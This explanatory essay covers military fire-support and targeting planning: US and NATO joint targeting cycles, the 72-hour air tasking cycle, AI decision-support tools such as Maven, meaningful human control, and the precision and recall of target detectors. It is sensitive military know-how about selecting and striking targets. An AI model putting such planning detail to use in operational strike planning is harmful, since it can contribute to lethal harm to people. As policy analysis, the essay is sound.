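# Automating fire support planning: target development, deliberate targeting and human judgement

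## How artillery and air strikes are planned

Fire support is the use of artillery, missiles and aircraft to help forces on the ground, at sea or on special operations. Planning it means deciding which enemy targets to strike, with what, when and in what order. A gun battery can answer a platoon's call for help within minutes. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a planned air strike takes three or four days from the commander's guidance to the bombing, even when the system works perfectly.

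Armed forces set out the process in doctrine, which is official guidance that staffs follow unless their commander has a good reason not to. The standard American text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), where "joint" means that more than one service takes part. NATO has a similar manual. The vocabulary is difficult, but most of the work it describes is office work, in which people gather information, fill in files, argue over a ranked list and write orders.

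### Who does what

At its simplest, an artillery strike needs only an observer, a fire direction centre and some guns. The observer, a soldier with a radio and perhaps a laser rangefinder or a small drone, spots a target and reports its position. The fire direction centre is the team that converts this position into a bearing, barrel elevation, propellant charge and fuze setting for the guns. The guns fire, the observer reports where the shells fell, and the centre corrects the aim.

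Several observers often request fire from the same guns at once. The fire support cell, in the headquarters of the force that needs the help, decides whether each request goes to guns, rockets or aircraft. Its staff also check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. A headquarters that commands land, sea and air forces together may set up a larger equivalent, the joint fires element.

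Intelligence staff work out what the enemy has, where it is and what each piece does for the enemy. They keep files on possible targets and maintain the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. After a strike they estimate the damage. The air operations centre, the air commander's headquarters, plans the day's sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and directs them once they are under way.

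The legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate in US forces, checks whether the chosen targets and the forces assigned to strike them comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may shoot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want an adviser immediately available at every level of command, but the commander makes the decision.

In a joint force, the joint force commander sets the objectives and approves the ranked list of targets, or delegates that approval. The subordinate component commanders for land, air, sea and special operations propose targets. A coordinating board, often chaired by the deputy commander, reviews the coming day's plan and leaves the current battle to the operations staff. For the few targets where the likely civilian harm or political fallout exceeds a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision.

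### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting means striking known targets on a schedule that staff have usually prepared days ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that were found, or that changed, too late for that schedule.

The same target can call for deliberate or dynamic targeting. In an example from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a land commander wants a bridge down at a particular hour to trap an enemy force. This is deliberate targeting, because the planners know the bridge and the hour in advance and can schedule aircraft against it. It becomes dynamic targeting if the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to use the bridge to attack. The commander then wants the bridge hit at once, but the scheduled aircraft are still on the ground, so the staff must find something that is already flying or on alert.

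The U.S. Air Force distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by how much notice planners get, though people often assume the difference is whether the target moves. Most mobile targets can go into an ordinary air plan if the staff know about them early enough. "On-call" targets are a mixed case. Planners prepare the strike in advance because they expect a target, such as a mobile missile launcher, to appear, but they cannot set a time until a sensor finds it.

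Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where and what the target is), track, target (choose and approve the means of attack), engage and assess. The standards of evidence are in principle the same as for deliberate targeting, but there is less time, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the file on a dynamic target may hold less detail. Air forces hold back only a small number of aircraft for dynamic targeting, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, so a sudden batch of several dozen urgent targets will be more than those aircraft can handle.

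### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases. In a hypothetical example, an enemy armoured division is preparing to attack across a river. It gets its diesel from a depot 150 kilometres behind the front. The depot has a dozen storage tanks, a pump house and a railway siding, and is half a kilometre from a village.

Phase 1 is the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. The commander states the operation's purpose (here, to stop the division from crossing), which kinds of target matter most and who may approve what. The staff also decide how they will recognise success, because phase 6 depends on it.

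Phase 2 is target development and prioritisation. Intelligence staff analyse the enemy as a set of systems. One of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's worked examples is fuel, which includes wells, refineries, pipelines, pumping stations and storage. A depot matters because of its place in that chain. Burning it the night before the attack achieves nothing if the division's trucks already carry a week's diesel, but might stop the attack if they are nearly empty. The analysts write this up in the target's file. After vetting, which checks the intelligence, and validation, which checks that the strike is lawful, permitted and useful, the depot goes on the joint target list. If there were conditions on how to attack it, it would go on a separate restricted list. Components then nominate targets from both lists for a given period, and the staff merge the nominations into a draft ranking.

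In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists compare the means available. They work out what kind and quantity of weapon would produce the intended effect, a process called weaponeering, and predict the harm to the village. The analysis is also supposed to cover electronic attack and other nonlethal means.

Phase 4 is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. The commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list. The intelligence agencies can also object at this point that the target is worth more intact. If the depot's radio traffic reveals which enemy units are refuelling and when, destroying the depot would end that source of intelligence.

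In phase 5, mission planning and execution, the units that received the orders plan their flights or fire missions in detail and carry them out. Before the strike, someone checks that the target is still at the location recorded in its file and that striking it would still serve the objective.

Phase 6 is combat assessment, which works at three levels. After a strike on a fuel depot, the first level is physical damage to parts of the target, such as three storage tanks on fire. The second is whether the depot has stopped issuing fuel, and the third is whether the division it supplies is running short. A strike can damage the tanks without causing a shortage, and it may take weeks to find out whether it has caused one.

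The phases have no fixed length, and staffs often work on several at once. Work on phases 1 and 2 may begin in peacetime, years before anyone needs the file.

### The army's shorter cycle

Land forces use a four-step method called decide, detect, deliver, assess. In the first step, fire support, intelligence and operations staff agree which kinds of target to look for, where they are likely to be, which sensors or units can find them, and how to attack each kind. They might agree that rocket launchers are the first priority, that two wooded valleys are the likely hiding places, that drones will watch both, and that a particular rocket battery will fire on any target confirmed by drone.

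The second step is to search for targets and track them, since a launcher may drive away between the sighting and the shot. The battery then fires. In the last step, the staff estimate the damage and decide whether to fire again.

Staff do most of the thinking before a target appears. By the time a launcher is found, for example, they have already agreed that launchers are worth shooting at and who should fire at them. The remaining task is to confirm that the object is a launcher and that nothing forbids firing at that place and time.

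The Joint Chiefs of Staff place the army method inside phase 5 of the larger cycle. The two also connect at the "decide" step, where the land component identifies targets that its own weapons cannot handle and nominates them for the joint list. The depot is one such target because it lies beyond the range of most guns, which is only a few tens of kilometres.

### Seventy-two hours to strike a depot

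Air forces plan on a schedule. The joint air tasking cycle begins 72 hours before the start of a 24-hour day of flying, and each stage ends with a document. The 72 hours are notional, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found the same key deadlines in a 2024 Air Force manual. That manual starts the cycle earlier, at 108 hours, with a review of long-range plans.

The first stage, guidance, runs from 72 to 60 hours before execution. Planners in the air operations centre turn the joint force commander's priorities into the air operations directive, which lists the day's tasks in order of importance. Suppose the first task is to suppress the enemy's air defences and the second is to cut the armoured division's fuel. The joint force commander also approves how to divide the air effort among such missions.

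Target development takes the next 24 hours, from 60 to 36. Despite its name, this stage is mostly nomination and ranking, because the depot's file already exists. The land component puts the depot on its list of nominations. The air operations centre merges that list with those from the other components, the board reviews the draft, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves it. The result is the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List, or prioritised target list. It may well contain more targets than the force can strike, in which case the staff draw a line where they expect aircraft or weapons to run out. They expect to strike the depot only if it ranks above that line.

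Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in recent years staffs have done most of this planning in Excel and PowerPoint, with different headquarters holding different copies. If staff move a building from the target list to the no-strike list because of new intelligence, but one headquarters is still working from yesterday's spreadsheet, the building may be bombed.

Weaponeering and allocation run from 48 to 18 hours before execution, so this stage begins half a day before the target list is final. Planners choose weapons for each target, then aircraft that can deliver them past the local defences. To save time, squadrons promise a set number of sorties each day with a general-purpose load, and planners assign these to targets. If a target needs something unusual, planners have to arrange it by phone. They then allocate escorts, jamming aircraft, surveillance, on-call rescue helicopters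 and tankers. The ideal match is often unavailable, so planners repeat these steps. The resulting document, the master air attack plan, is due about 24 hours before execution. For the depot, it might list four strike aircraft, two jammers and a shared tanker, at 2:10 a.m.

Between 18 and 12 hours beforehand, the staff turn the plan into orders in three documents. The air tasking order gives each mission its number, aircraft, call signs, radio frequencies, target location and time, and the amount of fuel each aircraft takes from each tanker. The special instructions cover procedures, mostly in prose. The airspace control order sets corridors, altitudes and closed areas so that aircraft do not hit each other or fly through artillery fire. The air tasking order and the airspace control order have rigid formats because machines read them.

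That leaves the squadrons 12 hours to plan their routes and brief their crews. Execution then lasts 24 hours, during which the air commander can redirect aircraft. If a drone shows civilian lorries queuing at the depot an hour before the strike, there is still time to delay or cancel it.

Assessment starts while the aircraft are still flying. Crews file mission reports, analysts compare images, and any recommendation to strike again goes into a later cycle. A damage report that arrives halfway through the day of execution comes in just as the target list for the day after tomorrow is closing. The air operations centre handles at least five daily orders at once: one under assessment, one being flown, one in production, one at the stage of targets and attack plan, and one that is still little more than guidance. Late changes are possible, but each one disrupts work that other people have finished.

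### Why artillery is simpler

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the air cycle as similar in concept to the army's but far more complex, as the depot mission shows. A battery within range has its guns, crews and shells in one place. It needs no escort, tanker or rescue plan, and it can switch targets within minutes. An aircraft has to fly to the target and back, and its mission depends on other missions that also depend on each other. Removing one tanker from the plan may therefore strand aircraft that have nothing to do with the depot. The air operations centre handles hundreds of targets this way in each cycle.

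Artillery fire also has to be kept clear of aircraft, because shells and rockets pass through the airspace they use. Ammunition is heavy, so its supply has to be planned in advance even when firing can be quick. US artillery units report what they have and forecast what they will need up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and wrong.

### Where AI decision support systems come in

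An AI decision support system is software that gathers data, analyses it with AI, and recommends or drafts decisions for people. It is not a weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define it by six functions: it takes in and organises many kinds of data, produces information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, shares its picture of the situation with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with older systems so nobody has to retype coordinates.

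The main US example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The US Army has connected it to the older system that controls its artillery. When a person approves a target, Maven passes the target data and the fire order to the guns. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for Maven. Each of these headquarters runs operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace.

For the air cycle, by contrast, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no tool in the open literature that manages the whole process. The US Air Force still produces the cycle's orders with a planning system it first fielded around 2000, though it has been trying out newer tools, some of which use AI.

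In 2018, before the current AI, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already urging commanders to automate targeting steps where possible, while warning them not to rely on the software for expertise. They gave the example of a weather forecast that a system imports automatically. The user may then base a decision about risk on it without knowing whether a forecaster has looked at it or whether it is out of date.

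### Where NATO differs

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has the same six phases as the American doctrine, in the same order, and long passages of the two texts match. The United States still attached ten reservations to it, including some about terminology and others that would change who does what in a headquarters.

The United States defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy. NATO's definition is much broader and covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can create a physical or psychological effect. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations, and its own intelligence staff run a quality check instead. It brings in a gender adviser during target development, but the United States declines to require that adviser's review before validation. The draft ranked list of targets appears in phase 3 of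 NATO's targeting cycle and in phase 2 of the American one. The United States would like NATO to adopt its arrangement, in which the air operations centre drafts the list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then builds the attack plan from it.

Political control is tighter in an alliance. NATO's North Atlantic Council, where the member governments are represented, approves the broad sets of targets before any commander picks from them. If there is doubt, NATO also presumes that a normally civilian object is not helping the enemy's military action. The United States rejects any such legal presumption.

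### The steps and who decides

In US practice the steps run as follows, with hours counted back from the start of the flying day.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the target file (no fixed time) | Intelligence, analysis of enemy systems, no-strike list | Target file; place on the joint or restricted target list | Joint force commander or a delegated board |
| Guidance (72–60) | Commander's objectives, results of earlier strikes | Air operations directive | Joint force commander sets priorities; air commander issues the directive |
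| Target development (60–36) | Components' nominations, current lists | Prioritised target list | Joint force commander or delegate |
| Weaponeering and allocation (48–18) | Target list, weapons data, harm estimates, available aircraft and crews | Master air attack plan | Air commander, on the planners' proposal |
| Order production (18–12) | Master air attack plan | Air tasking order, special instructions, airspace control order | Air operations centre staff, within the approved plan |
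| Execution (24 hours from 0) | Orders, latest intelligence | Strikes, mission reports | Air commander, who can redirect aircraft |
| Assessment (during and after) | Mission reports, imagery | Damage assessment, advice on striking again | Analysts advise; commanders decide on another strike |
| Army cycle: decide, detect, deliver, assess (no fixed time) | Commander's intent, sensor reports | Target priorities, fire orders, damage reports | Land commander, through the fire support staff |

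## What human judgement means in targeting

A commander, a board or a staff officer makes a decision at every step of the targeting cycle. Software can take over most of the work behind that decision while the same people still sign it. Whether the force loses anything depends on what those people were contributing, and the word "judgement" loosely covers several different contributions.

### Prediction and judgement

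Goldfarb and Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and developed the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from what is available, whether about the present or the future. "That shape under the trees is a rocket launcher" is a prediction, and so is "this bomb will collapse the pump house". Judgement is specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. For the fuel depot near the village, estimating the chance that fragments reach the houses is prediction, while deciding whether delaying the armoured division is worth that chance is judgement.

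Suppose a vehicle is either a launcher or a civilian lorry, and software gives a probability p that it is a launcher. Let V be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of destroying a lorry, on the same scale. The expected gain from firing exceeds the expected harm only if pV is greater than (1 − p)C, so p must exceed C/(V + C). If C is four times V, the threshold is 80 per cent. If C is 99 times V, it is 99 per cent. No headquarters works this way, and a favourable result would not make a strike lawful. But better sensors and algorithms improve only the estimate of p, so someone must still judge V and C. If a staff strikes whatever the software flags, an engineer who sets it to flag vehicles at 80 per cent has in effect set C at four times V, perhaps without noticing.

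People can sometimes make a judgement once and let a machine apply it many times. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives two conditions for full automation: someone can specify the decision in advance as "if X then Y", and there is plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies between patients.

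Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best in logistics and administration, where goals are clear and data plentiful. They see danger where goals are clear but data are poor, because a machine may then carry out its task efficiently against the wrong people. Intelligence and planning usually have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so they would have people and machines share that work. They would leave strategy and command to people, because the data are poor and the judgements hard.

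*JUDGE*, an early laboratory evaluation with fourteen officer cadets in Los Angeles, compared two ways of answering requests for air support. In one, the cadets decided when to send aircraft. In the other, they only stated how valuable it would be to destroy each target, and a computer combined those values with the chance of success, the time and the number of sorties left before resupply. The computer-assisted method reached about 90 per cent of the best possible score, against 40 per cent for the cadets' own decisions, because it did the calculations better. The score was based on the values the cadets had entered, so it left out anything they cared about but had not put into a number.

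Newer software makes the division between prediction and judgement harder to see. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe decision support systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and ranking them requires some view of what matters. A language model can output the statement that a depot is worth more intact than destroyed. One can still call this a prediction of what a competent planner would conclude, which becomes a judgement when someone with authority adopts it. If that person adopts it without thinking, the model's estimate of what each outcome is worth becomes the force's policy.

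### A soldier bathing and a railway siding

Philosophers have long argued about the "naked soldier", an enemy combatant whom a sniper catches bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier is a lawful target, but the sniper may feel that shooting would be wrong. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that a targeting system could identify such a soldier correctly but miss the reason for holding fire, because nobody can train it on every factor that might matter in a decision to kill. People can notice a relevant factor even when they were not looking for it.

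Planners of deliberate strikes face choices similar to those of a soldier aiming at one person. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the example of an oil refinery. Bombing it may wreck the plant beyond repair and start a fire that endangers the population, and the attacker may end up paying to rebuild it. Planners may therefore prefer to disable the refinery by nonlethal means, or leave it alone, even where the law would permit an attack.

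A supporter of automation could fairly reply to both examples that once somebody has thought of the rebuilding costs, the staff can add them to the model or put refineries on the restricted list. Wood and Rebera argue that human sensitivity to such things is uncodifiable, since otherwise engineers would probably have coded it already, but this is not convincing because modern systems learn from examples as well as from written rules. A model that can describe a video can detect that a soldier is bathing. Their stronger point is that a machine may do a person's task but cannot be held responsible for the result. Somebody has to decide whether bathing or a ruined refinery should count against a strike, and how heavily, and that should be somebody who can be held to account.

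Written guidance may also fail to capture what a commander wants. Ekelhof describes the political guidance behind NATO operations as often very broad and vague, and quotes a warning in U.S. Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in daily detail can fall into "blind target servicing", working down the target list with no strategy behind it.

Suppose the written guidance for the river battle is to cut the armoured division's fuel, and a ranking tool puts the depot's railway siding near the top of the target list. At the morning briefing, the commander mentioned wanting to use that railway the following week. A planner who was in the room would object to the target. A machine with a transcript might also flag it, by predicting the commander's view of the siding. But if the commander has never considered whether delaying the enemy is worth losing the railway, there is no preference to predict,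 and a planner has to ask.

### Degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a more exact way to describe how people and machines divide the work. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For the depot, the extremes might look like this.

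| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Analysts request images and look through them | Software directs the sensors and filters what analysts see |
| Analyse information | Analysts count tanks and estimate the fuel in them | Software finds the tanks and forecasts when the division will run short |
| Decide | Planners work out which targets to strike and with what | Software selects the target and the weapon |
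| Act | Staff type the order and telephone the battery | Software sends the order to the guns |

The deciding function has a ten-level scale of automation. At level one the computer gives no help. At level two it lists all the options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level seven it acts and then informs the person. At level eight it informs the person only on request, and at level nine only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level ten it acts without informing or consulting the person.

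In a semi-automated step, which corresponds to levels four and five, a person must accept the machine's result before it goes further. In a fully automated step, the result passes on without anyone accepting it. A step with a veto window counts as fully automated, because the result goes ahead even if the person with the veto does nothing.

"Human in the loop" means only that the system needs some human action to complete its task. With a "human on the loop", the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Neither phrase specifies which functions the person performs. For example, two programs for planning strikes on fuel sites could both have a human in the loop but give the planner very different choices. One shows the planner forty sites, with images, the doubts about each site and the likely result of leaving it alone. The other discards thirty-nine of the sites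 and shows the planner only the remaining one, with one weapon and an approval button.

That person may also be unable to intervene usefully. As Wood and Rebera point out, people may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may react too slowly. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that people can remain the final decision-makers without being involved enough or thinking critically enough. They are wary even of the word "support", because it assumes that the software helps.

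The four functions are useful for recording how designers have divided the work, but much less useful for predicting what a tired staff officer will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate automated systems, share the concern that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex workplaces.

### Control before the trigger

Much of the debate about human control concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. Ekelhof, who attended targeting courses and war games and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, thinks this focus is too narrow. By the time an aircraft takes off to bomb the depot, people have made decisions about the strike in every earlier phase of the targeting cycle. During validation alone, staff ask whether the strike suits the commander's desired end state, whether the target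 is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they did not attack. One intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

If so, software that does not control a weapon can still matter a great deal. A program may select which images an analyst sees, or label their contents with a term such as "hostile intent". Ekelhof argues that such tools can be as influential as those that release weapons, or more so, because each decision in the chain limits the ones after it. If a filter hides the images that show a school in the village, the people who later approve the strike may not know to ask about it.

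Ekelhof cites a study of operational data from US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. It concluded that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft's characteristics. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* extends the argument to the people who build and introduce a weapon. In its scenario, an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks whether the operator was in control. It would be better to also ask about the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon's use there.

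The opposing view is that none of this can replace a late, informed decision about the particular attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with putting human control at the centre of the debate. The group wanted international law to require human control over individual attacks. Earlier decisions all rest on predictions about conditions at the target when the weapon arrives. The analyst who finished the depot's file last spring cannot know that civilian lorries are queuing there tonight. Wood and Rebera imagine a recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer who watches the footage would see no weapon and take no further action, but if the same software controlled an autonomous weapon, its mistake could kill the person.

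The two camps worry about different mistakes. A late check can catch the lorries, or a misidentification visible on a screen. It is unlikely to reveal that a depot no longer supplies the division, because the crew cannot see that from the air. When many people share control, each may assume that somebody else has checked, and Ekelhof accepts that accountability can be lost. But the late decision is still indispensable wherever the facts at the target can change after the staff approve it. The latest useful moment depends on the weapon. For an unguided rocket it comes before launch, whereas an aircraft's crew can call off an attack until they release the bomb.

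### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Diplomats have mostly discussed these problems under two headings. The Netherlands requires "meaningful human control" when forces deploy autonomous weapons, and by 2018 more than two dozen states had endorsed that idea or a similar one. US policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that the two concepts have many parallels and that most of the disputes are marginal.

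In targeting, though, a person can have control without exercising judgement, or the reverse. An officer who can abort a strike but doesn't understand what the screen shows has some control but is not exercising judgement. A planner who weighed up a strike carefully yesterday has exercised judgement, and may have no control over the missile now in flight. The adjectives also differ, since "meaningful" implies a minimum, while "appropriate" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the weapon and the situation, possibly down to very little.

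Even supporters of the first phrase are unclear about how late or how direct the control must be. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the original argument by Richard Moyes of Article 36 did not entail physical control over the weapon. The abstract of a later article by Ekelhof, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Both phrases also grew out of arguments about weapons, so they are an awkward fit for a program that drafts a target list but does not fire anything.

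### Four questions for any step

A more practical question is whether the person responsible for a particular step had the time, information, competence and real power to say no.

The question of time covers the person's condition as well as the minutes available. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander who is close to the limit may be right to hand some tasks to a machine and save judgement for the rest, so this question can favour automation. A planner who no longer has to reconcile spreadsheets has longer to think about the depot, unless the headquarters uses the time saved to send more targets.

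The person also needs to see the evidence behind a recommendation, know how old that evidence is, and have some idea of what the software left out. Some relevant information, like the commander's remark about the railway, may not be in any database. The law also assesses commanders partly by what they could reasonably have known.

Competence means being able to recognise a wrong answer. War on the Rocks describes Cold War cases in which experienced operators overruled early-warning alerts because the machine's conclusion made no sense to them. It also discusses what safety researchers call the "ironies of automation", in which people who stop doing a task become less able to check the machine that does it. A planner who has never built a target file by hand may not know where errors usually occur.

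A person has real power if their refusal stops the process and they can refuse without suffering for it. An analyst who may add a comment, but whose superiors count approvals per hour, has little real power. Records of how often people reject recommendations, and what happens afterwards, give some evidence of whether people have such power. These records are hard to interpret alone, because an officer who has never rejected a recommendation may simply have received good ones. Checking this would require deliberately including a few bad recommendations, as researchers do in experiments on reliance.

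## Finding targets in sensor data

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video, because US forces were filming far more than their analysts could watch. Satellites add to the backlog. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from the satellites of one company, Maxar.

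### From image to candidate target

Suppose the staff planning the river battle want to find the armoured division's fuel lorries, which have left the depot and are parked in woods and villages. They start with drone video, satellite photographs, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in Maven. In earlier wars, such data came through separate systems, some of it as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

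Computer vision then marks objects in the images. Engineers train a model on pictures in which people have labelled each lorry, tank or aircraft. A single model might need 10,000 such pictures, according to The Economist's review *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The trained model draws boxes (yellow ones in Maven) on new images and gives each a label and a confidence score.

The objects that analysts look for take up very little of a satellite image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for the US government and produces computer-vision models for Maven. In the Council on Foreign Relations' public interview *Transforming Terrain*, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, compared the task with face recognition at an airport, where the face fills about 80 per cent of the picture. The objects NGA looks for fill roughly 0.00002 per cent, which is a patch of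 about 14 by 14 pixels in an image of a billion pixels.

Software also combines detections from different sensors, a process called data fusion. If a radar image shows a lorry and a receiver picks up a radio 150 metres away two minutes later, the software has to estimate whether both came from the same vehicle. It compares positions, times and types, and allows for each sensor's error. A wrong match can do more harm than no match, because it may add a military radio signal to a civilian lorry's record.

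An analyst reviews the result and accepts, rejects or corrects it, or asks for another image. Rear Admiral Michael Baker explained in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* that NGA runs computer vision first to help analysts choose which images to open. The analysts work out what the objects mean, and their observations go back into the models. An accepted mark becomes a candidate target with a type, a place and a time, but it still needs a file, vetting and validation.

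Correctly detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside, so the vehicle may not be a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 counter-terrorism raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim.

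### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision is the share of a detector's marks that are correct. Recall is the share of targets that it marks. The false-positive rate is the share of non-target objects that it marks.

An area might contain 10,000 objects that could pass for military vehicles, of which 100 are military vehicles. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would correctly mark 90 of the 100 and wrongly mark 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 marks would be right, so its precision would be about 15 per cent.

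This detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, which makes it about 95 per cent accurate, but a program that never marked anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

If b is the military share of the objects, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), which depends heavily on b. If half the objects are military, as they might be on a road full of tanks, the same detector produces 4,500 true marks and 250 false ones, a precision of about 95 per cent. High precision against a tank column is therefore weak evidence that the detector will be precise when it looks for fuel lorries in villages.

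Users can also set a confidence threshold, below which the software does not show a mark. Suppose a higher threshold cuts recall to 70 per cent and false positives to 0.5 per cent. The analyst now sees 70 true marks and about 50 false ones, but 30 military vehicles go unmarked. As with the threshold for firing, whoever sets this threshold is making a judgement, in this case about how many missed vehicles to accept to save an hour of an analyst's time. A confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance that the mark is correct. A model trained on images full of military vehicles may give scores that are too high where such vehicles are rare.

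Low precision is tolerable if somebody checks every mark. Checking 585 marks is much less work than checking 10,000 objects, and an attentive analyst will throw out most of the false alarms. Missed targets are harder to deal with, because an analyst who opens only the marked images never sees them. A headquarters could estimate how many targets were missed by having people search a random sample of the unmarked images.

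A second sensor can greatly raise precision. If two detectors each have the rates above and their errors are independent, keeping only the objects that both mark leaves 81 true marks and about 25 false ones, so roughly three in four are right. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a net that hides a lorry from a camera may also hide its heat, and a good decoy is built to fool several sensors.

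### Published test results

The best-known early figures come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In October 2021 its head of AI targeting, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, described a recent test in which AI alone scored 44 per cent, people alone about 85 per cent, and people using AI to direct their search more than 95 per cent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the time taken fell from more than 320 minutes to about one hour, and analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves.

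The magazine calls the first two figures "precision", and it matters whether that word is correct. If 44 per cent was the software's recall and the analysts looked only at what it marked, the team could not have found more than 44 per cent of the targets. So either the analysts also searched elsewhere, or the software made many false marks that they removed. In the second case, more than 95 per cent of what the team passed on may have been right, but nobody outside knows how many targets the team missed.

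According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified targets correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. In April 2024, the Kyiv Independent summarised Bloomberg's report and described the technology as improving but with a long way to go.

Reports about Maven's first months disagree even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the software was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says the early detections were wrong more than half the time and special operators in Somalia disconnected the software. The places and models may have differed, but both figures could be true of the same system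 because accuracy and precision differ widely when targets are rare.

All these numbers are out of date, because computer vision has improved a lot since. More recent figures from officials mostly cover speed and volume. Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told Congress in March that the agency's Maven programme produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. Combatant commands reported that Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest by up to 80 per cent in some cases. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, also reported an 80 per cent reduction, but in the delay while the models run.

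Neither official gave an error rate. NGA lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figure. It presumably has one, since its scheme for accrediting models covers accuracy, precision and location error, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. NGA had accredited two models by May 2025.

Over four days in a 2025 exercise, the US Air Force had AI software built under Maven recommend targets to its dynamic targeting teams while observers noted where experienced staff differed from the software. Fletcher reports in Military Times that the Air Force used the staff's more accurate information to refine the algorithms. That suggests people were still better at some of the work, but the Air Force did not say which parts or by how much.

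The public record does not show whether Maven now outperforms a trained analyst. An army that wants to rely on Maven needs to run its own tests on the terrain and vehicles it expects to encounter, and to report precision and recall separately.

### Snow, nets and plastic tanks

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American models were not adapted to snow or tanks. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, write that the targeting staff gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the models overnight. Tanks with their turrets blown off also caused problems, as *Point, click, destroy* recounts, and only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were chosen for Ukraine. By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians. Kraus writes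 that it sent 267 on its busiest day.

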